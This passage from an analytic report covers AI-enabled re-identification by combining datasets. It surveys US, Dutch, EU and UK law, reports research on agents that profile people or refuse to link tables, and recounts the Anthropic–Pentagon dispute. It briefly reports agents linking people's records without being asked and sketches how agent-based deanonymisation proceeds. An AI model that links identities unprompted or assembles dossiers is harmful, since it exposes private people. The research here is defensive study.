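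Part of the danger may also fall under harmful manipulation, which the Code defines to include personalised targeting of large populations or important decision-makers. But a manipulation test would probably start with an existing profile and measure how well the model uses it, so it might not measure how the model assembles one.

Companies can also test for this risk outside their frameworks. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, published in February 2025 for an agent that searches the web and writes reports, describes extra safety testing for web browsing and stronger privacy protections for personal information published online. These were sensible responses to the agent's abilities, but OpenAI took them for a particular product launch. A threshold in its framework would require the company to measure the ability in every new model and decide in advance what result would delay a release.

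### Should there be a threshold?

There are good reasons to test a model's ability to re-identify people before releasing the model. Re-identification is easier to test than most of the dangers on these lists, because an evaluator can compare the name a model gives with the right answer, whereas nobody can build a biological weapon to find out whether a model's advice works. The ability is also well documented, and the harm is difficult to reverse, both for the people named and for a company that has released the model's weights.

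The frameworks also give this ability too little weight in one respect. OpenAI's May framework, in its section on weapons, lists collecting public information within a field as an example of the lowest level of risk. That may be right for biology, where an amateur still has to understand the information and do laboratory work, but collecting public information can be most of an attack that uses personal data.

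A threshold that could delay a release is harder to justify. The largest harms so far, in Xinjiang and in Australia's Robodebt scheme, did not need advanced AI, so no model threshold would have prevented them. A model that can tell whether two records describe the same person is also better at useful work, such as linking hospital records to follow patients and checking bank customers against sanctions lists.

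There is also the technical difficulty that the same AI can score differently with different data, as in the forum example, where it scores 0% or 18%. An unchanged model that passes in March could exceed the threshold in June because someone published a new directory. Evaluators could avoid this by agreeing on a fixed collection of synthetic datasets, which would make models comparable, but the results would be weak evidence about any real combination.

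OpenAI argues that companies can often deal with manipulation better by monitoring use after release than by testing models beforehand. The argument is at least as strong for combining datasets. A single request to find the author of a post may come from a journalist or a stalker, but 10,000 such requests from one account are unlikely to be innocent, and only monitoring can reveal them. However, a company cannot monitor an open-weight model running on someone else's computer, so a test before release may be the last chance to act.

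A threshold also needs a number, and no one yet knows how to convert 16 points of uplift into an amount of harm. Companies could still measure and publish the uplift, testing each new model on the same synthetic people and reporting the cost per correct name. If that cost fell from $11 to a few cents between one model and the next, regulators would at least find out before blackmailers did.

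## Which laws treat a combination differently from its parts?

Most privacy and secrecy laws apply to one record, file or disclosure at a time, so a lawyer may approve the clinic's list and then the town's register without considering what the two together reveal about Ruth Adler. Some laws do treat a combination differently, but they developed separately in fields such as freedom of information, policing, welfare and military secrecy. Whether any of them would help Adler depends largely on who combines the two datasets and why.

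### Public records, private summaries

In the late 1970s, a journalist and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the rap sheet, a summary of a person's criminal record, of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI kept rap sheets on more than 24 million people. Arrests and convictions are mostly public record, so the requesters argued that a list of them should not be considered private.

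In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the US Supreme Court treated an FBI rap sheet, which compiles a person's criminal history, differently from the scattered public records behind it. Without the rap sheet, someone who wanted that history would have to search courthouses and police stations around the country. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, called this difficulty "practical obscurity" and held that a private citizen's interest in preserving it outweighs the public's interest in the rap sheet. The FBI can therefore refuse all requests for private citizens' rap sheets without weighing each one. The Justice Department's *FOIA Update*, which advises agencies on freedom of information requests, highlighted the Court's finding of "a strong privacy interest" in compiled computerised information.

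If a federal agency had joined the clinic's list to the register, it could use this reasoning to refuse a request for the result. But the decision concerns only what agencies must release, so it doesn't stop a neighbour from joining the tables at home, or background-check companies from compiling criminal histories from court files and selling them.

Practical obscurity also depends on how hard it is to search for records, and searching has become easier since 1989. If an AI agent can read every online court index in an hour, a requester could argue that the FBI's summary no longer reveals anything obscure. An agency could reply that its summary is more complete and trustworthy than anything an AI agent would assemble, which is true for now. Still, the legal protection will weaken as searching gets easier, unless courts decide that people deserve the obscurity they used to have.

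### From one journey to a month of them

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant for a search. Courts have had to decide whether watching someone for a long time can be a search even when no single moment of watching is one.

| Case | What the police obtained | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Knotts*, 1983 | A car's route on one journey, with the help of a radio beeper | No |
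| *Maynard*, 2010 (appeals court) | A car's movements over 28 days, from a GPS tracker | Yes, because of what the whole revealed |
| *Jones*, 2012 (the same car) | The same | Yes, because officers had attached the tracker to the car |
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | At least seven days of phone-mast records | Yes |
| *Chatrie*, 2026 | Two hours of phone location data | Yes |

*Maynard* introduced the mosaic theory to this part of the law. Judge Douglas Ginsburg accepted that anyone could have seen the car on any single journey, but he treated the month of journeys differently for two reasons. No stranger would see them all, so the driver had not, in practice, exposed the whole month to the public. The journeys together also revealed things that no single trip did. An observer learns little from a woman's visit to a gynaecologist, but can guess that she is pregnant if she visits a baby shop a few weeks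 later.

The Supreme Court upheld the result in *Jones* on the narrower ground that the police had trespassed on the car. Five justices nevertheless agreed that long-term tracking could violate a reasonable expectation of privacy, partly because following a suspect for weeks had once been too difficult and expensive to do often. This resembles the argument from practical obscurity, since in both cases the Court protected information that had previously stayed private because it was hard to collect.

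*Carpenter* extended Fourth Amendment protection to location records that phone companies already had. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, but left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be.

### Two hours in Virginia

In May 2019, a man who appeared to be talking on a phone robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. With no suspect, the police got a warrant requiring Google to search its Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google first gave them data, without names, on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. The police picked nine of these users and received two hours of their movements, still without names. They then picked three and received their names, including Okello Chatrie's.

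On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) held that the police had carried out a search. The government had argued that two hours of data reveals little, because a single stop at a doctor's office does not show why someone went. Justice Elena Kagan gave three answers for the majority:

- A short record can be very revealing. One trip to an abortion clinic, a defence lawyer or a political rally may be exactly what someone wants to keep private.
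- The Fourth Amendment does not depend on how much the police learn. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house.
- The police can choose their two hours from a database that covers all of a person's movements, at any time they like. A limit on how much they take does little to limit that power.

*Chatrie* therefore protects even brief location records, and the police can't avoid needing a warrant by asking for less. Aggregation still matters in the third answer, but the dangerous collection is now Google's database, however little the police take from it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked why two hours of digital tracking should differ from two hours of an officer following the same car. Part of the answer is that the officer has to choose a target beforehand, whereas someone with the database can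 choose afterwards from everyone in it.

Scholars disagree about how far the ruling goes. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it "narrow and incremental", while Kerr calls it surprising and expansive in *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*. The holding covers only phone location, which supports the narrow reading. But the majority also said that people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary phone apps, and most apps send data to a company, which supports the expansive reading.

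The Court did not decide whether this warrant was valid. Google moved Location History onto users' own phones in 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants, but other companies still hold similar data. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect customers' precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long it can keep them.

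The mosaic question is still open where the individual pieces are not protected. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, ask whether the police need a warrant to map someone's movements with number-plate cameras, each of which records only a public road. Public writing is even harder to protect on this reasoning. An agent that reads ten years of forum posts may learn as much about the author as a tracker would reveal, but the author wanted other people to read them. A detective who matched the clinic's published list against the public register would probably not be searching Adler in the legal sense.

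### The Computer Matching Act

In the 1960s, US officials proposed a national data centre that would bring together what federal agencies knew about each person. The public outcry led to the Privacy Act of 1974. In 1988 Congress amended it with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, which regulates how federal agencies match records by computer.

Before two agencies run a "matching program", they must sign a written agreement that states its purpose, its legal basis, the records involved and the results they expect. A board inside each agency reviews the agreement, and the public gets notice. If a match suggests that someone isn't entitled to a benefit, the agency generally has to verify the information independently and give that person a chance to contest it before cutting the payment. Australia's Robodebt scheme instead left people to disprove debts that the government had calculated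 from a match.

The act is weak because it defines a matching program narrowly. The definition mainly covers comparisons of records to check eligibility for federal benefits, recover debts from those benefits, or examine federal payroll and personnel files. The act exempts research that does not affect particular people, some uses of tax data, and matches that law enforcement agencies run while investigating named individuals. As a result, it may not cover matching records to find people to deport, although it does cover matching them to find pensioners with undeclared income.

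The 2025–2026 lawsuits over federal data sharing show how little the act covers. The League of Women Voters (2026) sued over SAVE, the system that checks voters' citizenship. Its amended complaint invoked the matching rules only to the extent that agencies were also using SAVE to decide eligibility for federal benefits. The League's April brief argued that the agencies had not followed those rules, but its broader claims concerned other parts of the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act.

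Those broader claims succeeded at first. In June 2026, Sooknanan (2026) set aside the expanded system in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. The Privacy Act generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's record without written consent, but it allows a "routine use" that is compatible with the reason for collecting the record. An agency can announce new routine uses itself, but Sooknanan held that an announcement is not enough, because the Social Security Administration had collected its data to administer benefits and confirm permission to work, not to check voters.

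The opinion also quotes a clause in the 1988 act under which nothing in the act authorises "a national data bank that combines, merges, or links information on individuals" from other agencies' systems. This prevents an agency from citing the 1988 act as its permission, but it does not ban the project, and the agency may find permission in another law.

The government relied on a 1996 immigration law that forbids anyone to restrict the exchange of citizenship or immigration information with the immigration authorities, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (September 2026), the Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's ruling, reasoning that the 1996 law probably overrides the limits on disclosure in the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that the 1996 law prevents officials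 from imposing restrictions but leaves those in other statutes in place. The majority called this distinction illusory because an official who refuses to share data has to invoke some law.

The order is a prediction about the outcome, not a final judgment. Its reasoning depends on a law about citizenship and immigration status, so it supports sharing diagnoses or bank details much less. But the order shows how one sentence in a 1996 law can remove a protection that Congress wrote with data banks in mind.

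For Adler, the 1988 act would apply if a federal agency compared patient records with another file to see who qualified for a disability benefit, but not if the clinic, the town or a neighbour made the match for their own purposes.

### The Dutch court and SyRI

European courts have been more willing to judge a matching system as a whole. In 1983, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a planned census and concluded that no personal data is insignificant any longer, because computers can link records and an item that means little in one file may matter a great deal in another.

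In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague applied similar thinking to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare, tax and labour fraud. The law behind SyRI allowed agencies to link 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, debts, benefits and health insurance. An intermediary replaced names with codes before matching the files. A risk model then selected people worth investigating, and names were restored only to their records. The *Chatrie* case also involved coded records, held by Google, that were narrowed to a shortlist before names were attached.

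The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it, but it struck down the SyRI legislation because it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government would not reveal the risk model or the indicators and did not have to tell people that it had processed their data, so neither the court nor the people in the files could check whether the interference was proportionate. The court also noted that the state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, where it could reinforce prejudice against people who were poor or had a migrant background.

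If a Dutch authority joined Adler's two tables to find benefit fraud, this reasoning would apply even though one table was public and the other had no names. The American act mostly requires agencies to follow a procedure, while the Dutch court considered whether the benefits justified the linking and whether it could be checked. The Dutch approach is harder to avoid through a narrow definition, but it is less predictable, since an agency may not know that a system is disproportionate until a court rules against it. The ruling also does not forbid a more transparent successor.

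### Secrets made from unclassified facts

US rules on classified information come closest to defining the mosaic effect. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that meets the ordinary standard for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

The ordinary standard requires an official to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause. This partly answers the old complaint about the intelligence agency's telephone book. The official has to say what a thousand entries reveal together, such as the size of a secret office, and not just that a thousand are worse than one.

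Adler's epilepsy fits the first half of this definition, since only the join links it to her name. But her diagnosis is not a matter of national security, and the order covers only information that the federal government owns, produces or controls. An outsider who assembles the same facts from newspapers does not break any classification rule by doing so.

The Atomic Energy Act is an exception because it restricts data on nuclear weapon design regardless of who produced it. A private person's combination of information can therefore be treated as secret. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author said came from public sources and interviews. The government argued partly that the article would combine concepts that nobody had published together before. It could not stop other people from making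 the same combination, and it dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

### Counting people in bulk data

The Justice Department's 2025 rule on bulk sensitive data prohibits or restricts certain transactions that would give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or people and companies connected with them, access to large amounts of Americans' data. The prohibited transactions include selling the data through a broker. The amount of data that triggers the rule depends on the kind of data.

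| Kind of data | Threshold over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Other detailed biological data, such as protein profiles | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health records | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial records | More than 10,000 people |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as a device number with a name | More than 100,000 people |

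The rule accounts for combination in two ways. First, a dataset that mixes several kinds of data gets the lowest threshold of any kind it contains. For example, 2,000 health records fall below the limit of 10,000, but if the file also includes location data from those patients' phones, the limit drops to 1,000 and the rule applies. Second, the rule generally covers data even without names. Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn't a Safe Legal Harbor* (2026) cites this as a sign that regulators now consider whether someone could identify people by combining datasets.

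The rule has no minimum for precise location data from listed sensitive government sites, or for sensitive data that a seller markets as concerning current or recent federal personnel. Before the rule existed, researchers tested the sale of service members' details for $0.12 each. The rule would probably cover such a sale if the buyer were in one of the six countries.

However, sales add up over a year only when the same seller supplies the same buyer. If ten brokers each sold one Chinese company location data on a different 900 devices, each broker would stay under the limit, but the company would have data on 9,000 devices, nine times the threshold. The rule also excludes information that is lawfully available from public records or widely distributed media. A name, address and birth date do not count as linked identifiers on their own, so Adler's register would be exempt. The clinic's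 list would be far too short to count.

### When a nameless record is personal data

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Breyer* (2016) that a method does not count if the law forbids it or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

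The same record can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments and sent some of them to the accounting firm Deloitte. Each comment carried a code instead of a name, and only the board could match codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the board had not told the commenters about Deloitte.

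The Court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them, so it matters whether Deloitte could realistically identify the commenters. But the board could identify them, and its duty to tell them who would receive their data applied when it collected the comments. The board therefore had that duty even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

In Adler's case, every row of the list is personal data for the clinic, which has the original files. Once the town puts its register online, Adler's row is also personal data for almost anyone with internet access. The status of the hepatitis row is less certain, because the row fits two men and an outsider would need one more fact to tell them apart. The asthma row matches nobody in the register. So a single file can contain rows with different legal statuses, and the person holding it may not know which are which.

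### What cheaper matching does to the legal test

The European test includes cost and technology, so better AI can change the legal status of old data even if the law stays the same. Paying an investigator $50 an hour to spend three hours on each of 1,250 interviews would cost $187,500, which a court might well consider disproportionate. Li reported that an AI agent cost under $0.50 per attempt, so trying each interview once would cost less than $625.

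An inexpensive attempt to identify people can still fail. Wen and Li accepted matches for only 3.4% of those interviewed. On that evidence, most of the interviewees may still be unidentifiable, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones can be identified. A cautious publisher would therefore have to treat the whole collection as personal data, with duties such as having a legal basis for using it and answering people's requests for access. Those who have already downloaded it may have acquired the same duties without realizing it.

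A broad definition can also cause problems. If personal data includes anything that a future model might link to a person, then weather readings from someone's garden could qualify, and a hospital would have less reason to remove names before sharing records. The test in *Breyer* avoids these problems because it excludes data when the risk of identification is insignificant. To apply it, courts will need evidence of how often an attack succeeds as well as what it costs, which the evaluations described earlier could provide.

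In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacked reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation had them. Nor would it become personal data for that organisation merely because a possible later recipient could identify the person. The Commission presented this as a clarification of the Court's rulings. The change would spare companies full data protection duties when they hold codes they cannot link to people.

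The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the new definition, arguing that it went further than the Court had. The part about later recipients is the most troubling for combinations, because a company could sell one part of a combination to a buyer who held the rest while maintaining that its own part was never personal data. The change would take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on it.

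In Britain, it has been a crime since 2018 to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for de-identifying it. The law allows defences for preventing crime, acting in the public interest and testing whether the protection works. If the clinic were British, this offence would fit the neighbour who attached Adler's name to her diagnosis better than any of the American laws above. It would still be hard to enforce, because someone who makes the match on a home computer and keeps quiet leaves little evidence.

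### Can mosaic arguments justify withholding anything?

David Pozen argued that agencies used the mosaic theory in ways nobody could disprove. After the attacks of September 2001, for instance, the US government refused to name hundreds of people it had detained. It argued that a full list could help terrorists work out how the investigation was proceeding, and a federal appeals court accepted this in 2003. In 2002, another appeals court had rejected a similar argument for closing deportation hearings, because the government could have used it to close any public hearing, including a criminal trial.

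The danger is sometimes real, though. An agency may not know what a foreign intelligence service already has, and explaining how the pieces fit together could give away the secret. Pozen proposed that judges examine agencies' claims of this danger more closely, instead of deferring to them because the subject is complicated.

An agency that wants to withhold a document because of what it could reveal in combination with other information could measure the document's combination uplift. It could give a test team a current AI agent and the public information an adversary would have, then compare what the team works out with and without the document. If the document makes no difference, the case for withholding it is weak. If the other pieces of information are secret, a judge could review the results in private. The test wouldn't settle every case, since a foreign government may know things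 the team does not, but it would make the agency's claim falsifiable.

Governments also use the theory selectively. In *Halkin*, US officials argued that merely confirming whose messages they had intercepted could reveal a surveillance programme. In *Chatrie*, they argued that two hours of someone's movements revealed little. Both claims could be true, but a court that asks for evidence of aggregation from a citizen complaining about the police should also ask for it from an agency that wants to keep a secret.

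### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

In all the location cases, the police collected the data themselves or compelled a company to provide it. Agencies can also buy location data. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* describes records showing that US border officials bought hundreds of thousands of location points from a broker called Venntel, a small fraction of the data available to them. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, found that some government bodies had concluded that the Fourth Amendment regulates such purchases, but that most considered buying data a valid way to bypass it.

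*Chatrie* did not settle whether its reasoning applies when the government buys location data. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that it should, because people who use a weather or prayer app have not chosen to share their movements with the government any more than Chatrie had. The opposing argument is that the government compels no one when it buys data that any company can buy. That reasonably describes the sale, but the person whose movements are being sold is usually not a party to it.

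Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has also argued that the Fourth Amendment is not a concern when location data carry an advertising number instead of a phone number. The experiments on location traces weaken this argument, since a few points were enough to tell most people apart. An advertising number also doesn't hide the address where a phone spends every night, which can help identify its owner.

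Courts may take years to resolve this. Agencies rarely disclose their data purchases, so few people know they have anything to challenge, and Chatrie's case took seven years to reach its ruling. Meanwhile, the agencies' internal rules are loose. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, intelligence agencies are supposed to give "sensitive" commercial data extra protection under a 2024 framework, but each agency decides what is sensitive, and location tracking does not automatically qualify.

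AI makes the loophole more useful, because an agency that buys billions of records no longer needs enough analysts to read them all. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, cites a *New York Times* report that talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic collapsed because the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models to analyse commercial bulk data on Americans, including location and web browsing. Scott works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that is also suing over SAVE.

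A US federal law requires agencies to report on data mining, but it covers only searches for patterns. Agencies don't have to report searches that start with a named person and look for their connections, and they face no penalty for ignoring the law. Christopher Marcum, a former White House data official, said in CyberScoop's *Government data mining has gone too far* that the law has had no "measurable effect on protecting against mosaic effects".

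The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Because the bill's reach depends on what requires a warrant, *Chatrie* may have widened it to include brief location records. The bill would not affect private buyers, or records that agencies already hold and want to match. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Similar legislation, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

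## Who can prevent a harmful combination, and at what cost?

The clinic removed Ruth Adler's name before publishing her diagnosis, and the town's register contains no health information. A neighbour could still link her to the diagnosis by asking an AI model to compare the two files, and the request would look like ordinary office work. The clinic, the town and the AI company can each truthfully say that someone else supplied what made the combination dangerous.

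Existing law often doesn't cover harmful combinations, so preventing them depends heavily on the choices of AI developers, data holders and large customers. Each sees only part of a combination and gives something up by blocking it.

### AI developers

A company that runs its own model can see what people ask and which files they attach. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, give it standing instructions, or watch accounts for suspicious patterns. But a harmful combination is hard to recognise when every piece is harmless.

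Patil and colleagues tested this with 119 invented scenarios in which several AI agents each held one table. For example, one agent had customers' names, another had their purchases, and a third had insurance claims. An attacking model questioned the agents one at a time. It might learn that a customer called John had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but had no diagnosed heart condition, and infer that he was privately worried about his heart. Other questions required combining tables for a harmless purpose, such as spotting duplicate claims, so an agent that refused everything would also fail.

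Three of the defences were:

- Reasoning alone. Each agent considered the question step by step, using only its own table.
- Modelling the questioner. Each agent also estimated what the questioner already knew and wanted to find out.
- Shared voting. The agents pooled their records of past questions and answers, then voted. One vote against was enough to refuse.

The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful combinations blocked, and the second is the share of harmless tasks completed.

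| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Modelling the questioner | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Shared voting | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Agents that relied on reasoning alone already failed about a third of the harmless tasks, and shared voting did not measurably raise that failure rate. Modelling the questioner lowered success on these tasks by 12 or 13 percentage points for Qwen and Gemini, but by only two for GPT-5. Even with shared voting, the agents blocked the harmful request and completed its harmless counterpart in only 53% to 62% of pairs.

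In both of the stronger defences, Patil and colleagues gave the agents a list of the sensitive combinations, which a real data holder would seldom have. With that list and a record of earlier questions, GPT-5 blocked 92% of harmful combinations without modelling the questioner. With the same information, Gemini blocked only 39% and Qwen 30%. More capable models therefore seem better at using such a list, but someone still has to write it. A company could list the dangerous combinations among its own databases, whereas the clinic would have to guess what the town might publish.

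Shared voting also requires the data holders to tell each other who asked what. Departments of one company could do that, but a clinic, a town and a data broker have no common record of questions, and building one would create another sensitive dataset. An attacker could also ask each question from a different account, which the test did not cover.

### When the request gives the purpose away

A simpler defence is to tell the model not to link identities, which Ko and colleagues tested on their benchmark of paired tables. When the user named a target, the instruction cut Claude 4.5's rate of successful links from 98% to 3% and GPT-5's from 85% to 2%. Claude's score for completing the task fell from 0.99 to 0.45, while GPT-5's fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. An older model, o4-mini, still made the link in 20% of cases.

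Some of Claude's lost score may be acceptable, since these users were asking for a link. In one example, however, the user suspects a customer of posting anonymous reviews to boost a product's ratings. That could be a legitimate fraud investigation, but a company could use the same wording to hunt for a critic, and the model has no way to check which it is.

Chen and colleagues added a similar instruction to their profiling agent, and it had almost no effect. They tested four stages of the agent's work, such as scoring search results and extracting facts, with 389 to 586 requests at each stage. Three of the four models never refused. The fourth, GPT-4o, refused 6.88% of requests at the reasoning stage and none at the other stages.

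The difference is probably that Ko and colleagues' models had access to the whole task, while each request in the profiling agent covered one small step. A request to list the facts on a web page does not reveal that the user is building a dossier. For much the same reason, Lermen and colleagues doubted that developers can reliably tell misuse from benign tasks. Their own attack consisted of summarising posts, searching for similar profiles and comparing candidates, all of which a recruiter might do. An attacker who builds an agent also writes its instructions, and would leave this one out.

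That leaves monitoring across many requests. Chen and colleagues suggest filters that look for repeated profiling, and a company can notice an account that investigates thousands of people. But rare misuse creates the same problem as rare matches. Suppose one in 10,000 tasks is an attempt to expose someone, and a filter stops 90% of those attempts and only 1% of harmless tasks. In a million tasks, it would stop 90 attempts and 9,999 harmless tasks, so more than 99% of the tasks it stopped would be harmless. A company could send flagged accounts to human reviewers instead, but its staff would then read many innocent people's requests.

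Safeguards at the large companies don't apply to an open-weight model running on a private computer. They still help against people who lack the skill or patience to run their own model, and against AI agents that link datasets without being asked.

### Platforms and data holders

A platform can see who downloads its data and how much they take, but it usually cannot track the copies afterwards. Most of its useful measures therefore come before or during access.

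Websites can make bulk collection harder by limiting how many profiles each visitor can read. The system that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts searched about 89,000 candidates. At 1,000 profiles a day, one visitor would need about three months to collect that many. Someone with 89 accounts could do it in a day, so the site also has to recognise accounts that belong to the same person. The limit would do little against an agent that starts with one user's posts and searches the open web. It would also get in the way of archivists and of researchers who study online behaviour.

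Removing the fields that make a join possible is more dependable. If the clinic had published birth years instead of full birth dates, the neighbour would probably have found many women who matched Adler's row. Researchers could no longer use the list to study whether epilepsy varies with the season of birth, but they would lose little else. A clinic that supplies several research groups can also give each group different patient codes, so that they cannot join their files by code. Groups with a good reason to combine their results would then have to come back to the clinic.

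Published files contain hidden data that can link them to other datasets, and their owners may never notice it. Of the 49 PDFs that Chen and colleagues' agent collected, 15 revealed the author and the software used to make them. Seven of 49 images still had hidden data such as the creator, camera model and location. A website can delete such data automatically when someone uploads a file, and readers lose almost nothing. Chen and colleagues also recommend that websites stop linking a person's profiles without permission, and that award announcements use initials where a full name is unnecessary.

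Before release, reviewers can compare the new data with what is already public, but they cannot check it against a register that goes online later. The clinic could have kept more control by letting researchers send questions to a server instead of downloading the list. The clinic could then have switched the server off when the register appeared.

A server can also log joins, recording who combined which datasets and why. OpenSAFELY, the English system for research on patient records, publishes a log of the programs researchers run. Logs rarely stop the first misuse, but they let an auditor find it and trace what happened to the results. US immigration officials could not promise that they had found every copy of the Medicaid file, which is the sort of thing a good log would let them check. But a log covers only the joins people make inside the system.

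Holding less data is a stronger safeguard than any of these. When Google moved Location History onto users' phones, it gave up a central database that the police could search, and with it whatever Google could have learned from that data. Few platforms have much reason to do the same. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten platforms that had added AI features, and half explicitly used people's posts to help generate the AI's answers. When the researchers reported privacy problems to the platforms concerned, only one indicated that it intended to act.

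People can prevent some harmful combinations themselves. Adding hidden text to a personal page, to distract an AI or feed it false facts, disrupted the profiling agent at most 0.23% of the time. Deleting the information worked better. Chen and colleagues used the agent's reports to help volunteers send specific erasure requests, and some publishers removed the original pages and later copies. But three-quarters of the participants found information about themselves that others had published without their consent, and most people will never see such a report.

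### The Pentagon and its suppliers

A company that sells AI to a government can restrict what the government does with it. In January 2026, the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

On 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive refused to drop them. His argument about surveillance relied on the mosaic effect. He wrote that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

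Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Both sides may have been sincere, because they may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". If the term covers more than illegal spying, an agency could promise to obey the law and still conduct mass surveillance by analysing data it has bought lawfully.

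Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the second problem is real. Their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) introduced the argument that US statutes do not stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. They filed it in March, three months before the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie*, but that ruling did not settle whether agencies may buy such data.

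### What OpenAI agreed to

The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI the day after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes parts of the contract. The first version allowed all lawful purposes and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing legal authorities. This did little to address Amodei's complaint about what existing law allows.

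After widespread criticism, the two sides agreed on stricter wording, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that nobody had formally signed it. The new terms bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the system to spy on Americans at home, which expressly includes deliberately tracking them with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

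The mention of purchased data is a substantial improvement, because it names the practice that the law leaves open. Three gaps remain:

- The terms prohibit "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. An agent may link people's records when nobody has asked it to, as Claude 4.5 often did in Ko and colleagues' tests, and it is unclear whether the terms would cover the result.
- They refer to "personal or identifiable information". A military lawyer might argue that this leaves out location data labelled only with an advertising number, much as the immigration authorities have argued about the Fourth Amendment.
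- They protect only Americans, and bind only the Pentagon.

Besides the contract's wording, OpenAI has other ways to oversee how the Pentagon uses its models. It provides the models only through the cloud, runs and can update the software that screens requests, and has staff with security clearance working alongside the users. OpenAI says these measures let it check independently that the Pentagon respects the contract's limits. If the Pentagon breaks them, OpenAI says it could end the contract, though it does not expect to have to.

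The Intercept (2026) said OpenAI's shifting messages raised more questions than they answered. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, accepted that the original language had left legitimate questions open. In remarks quoted by TechRadar, he said the new language addressed them, but that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

### The lawsuits

The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by declaring the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts. It cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting work to the company. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws, and the courts disagreed.

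In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. That fear applies more to weapons and battlefield planning than to the analysis of purchased browsing records.

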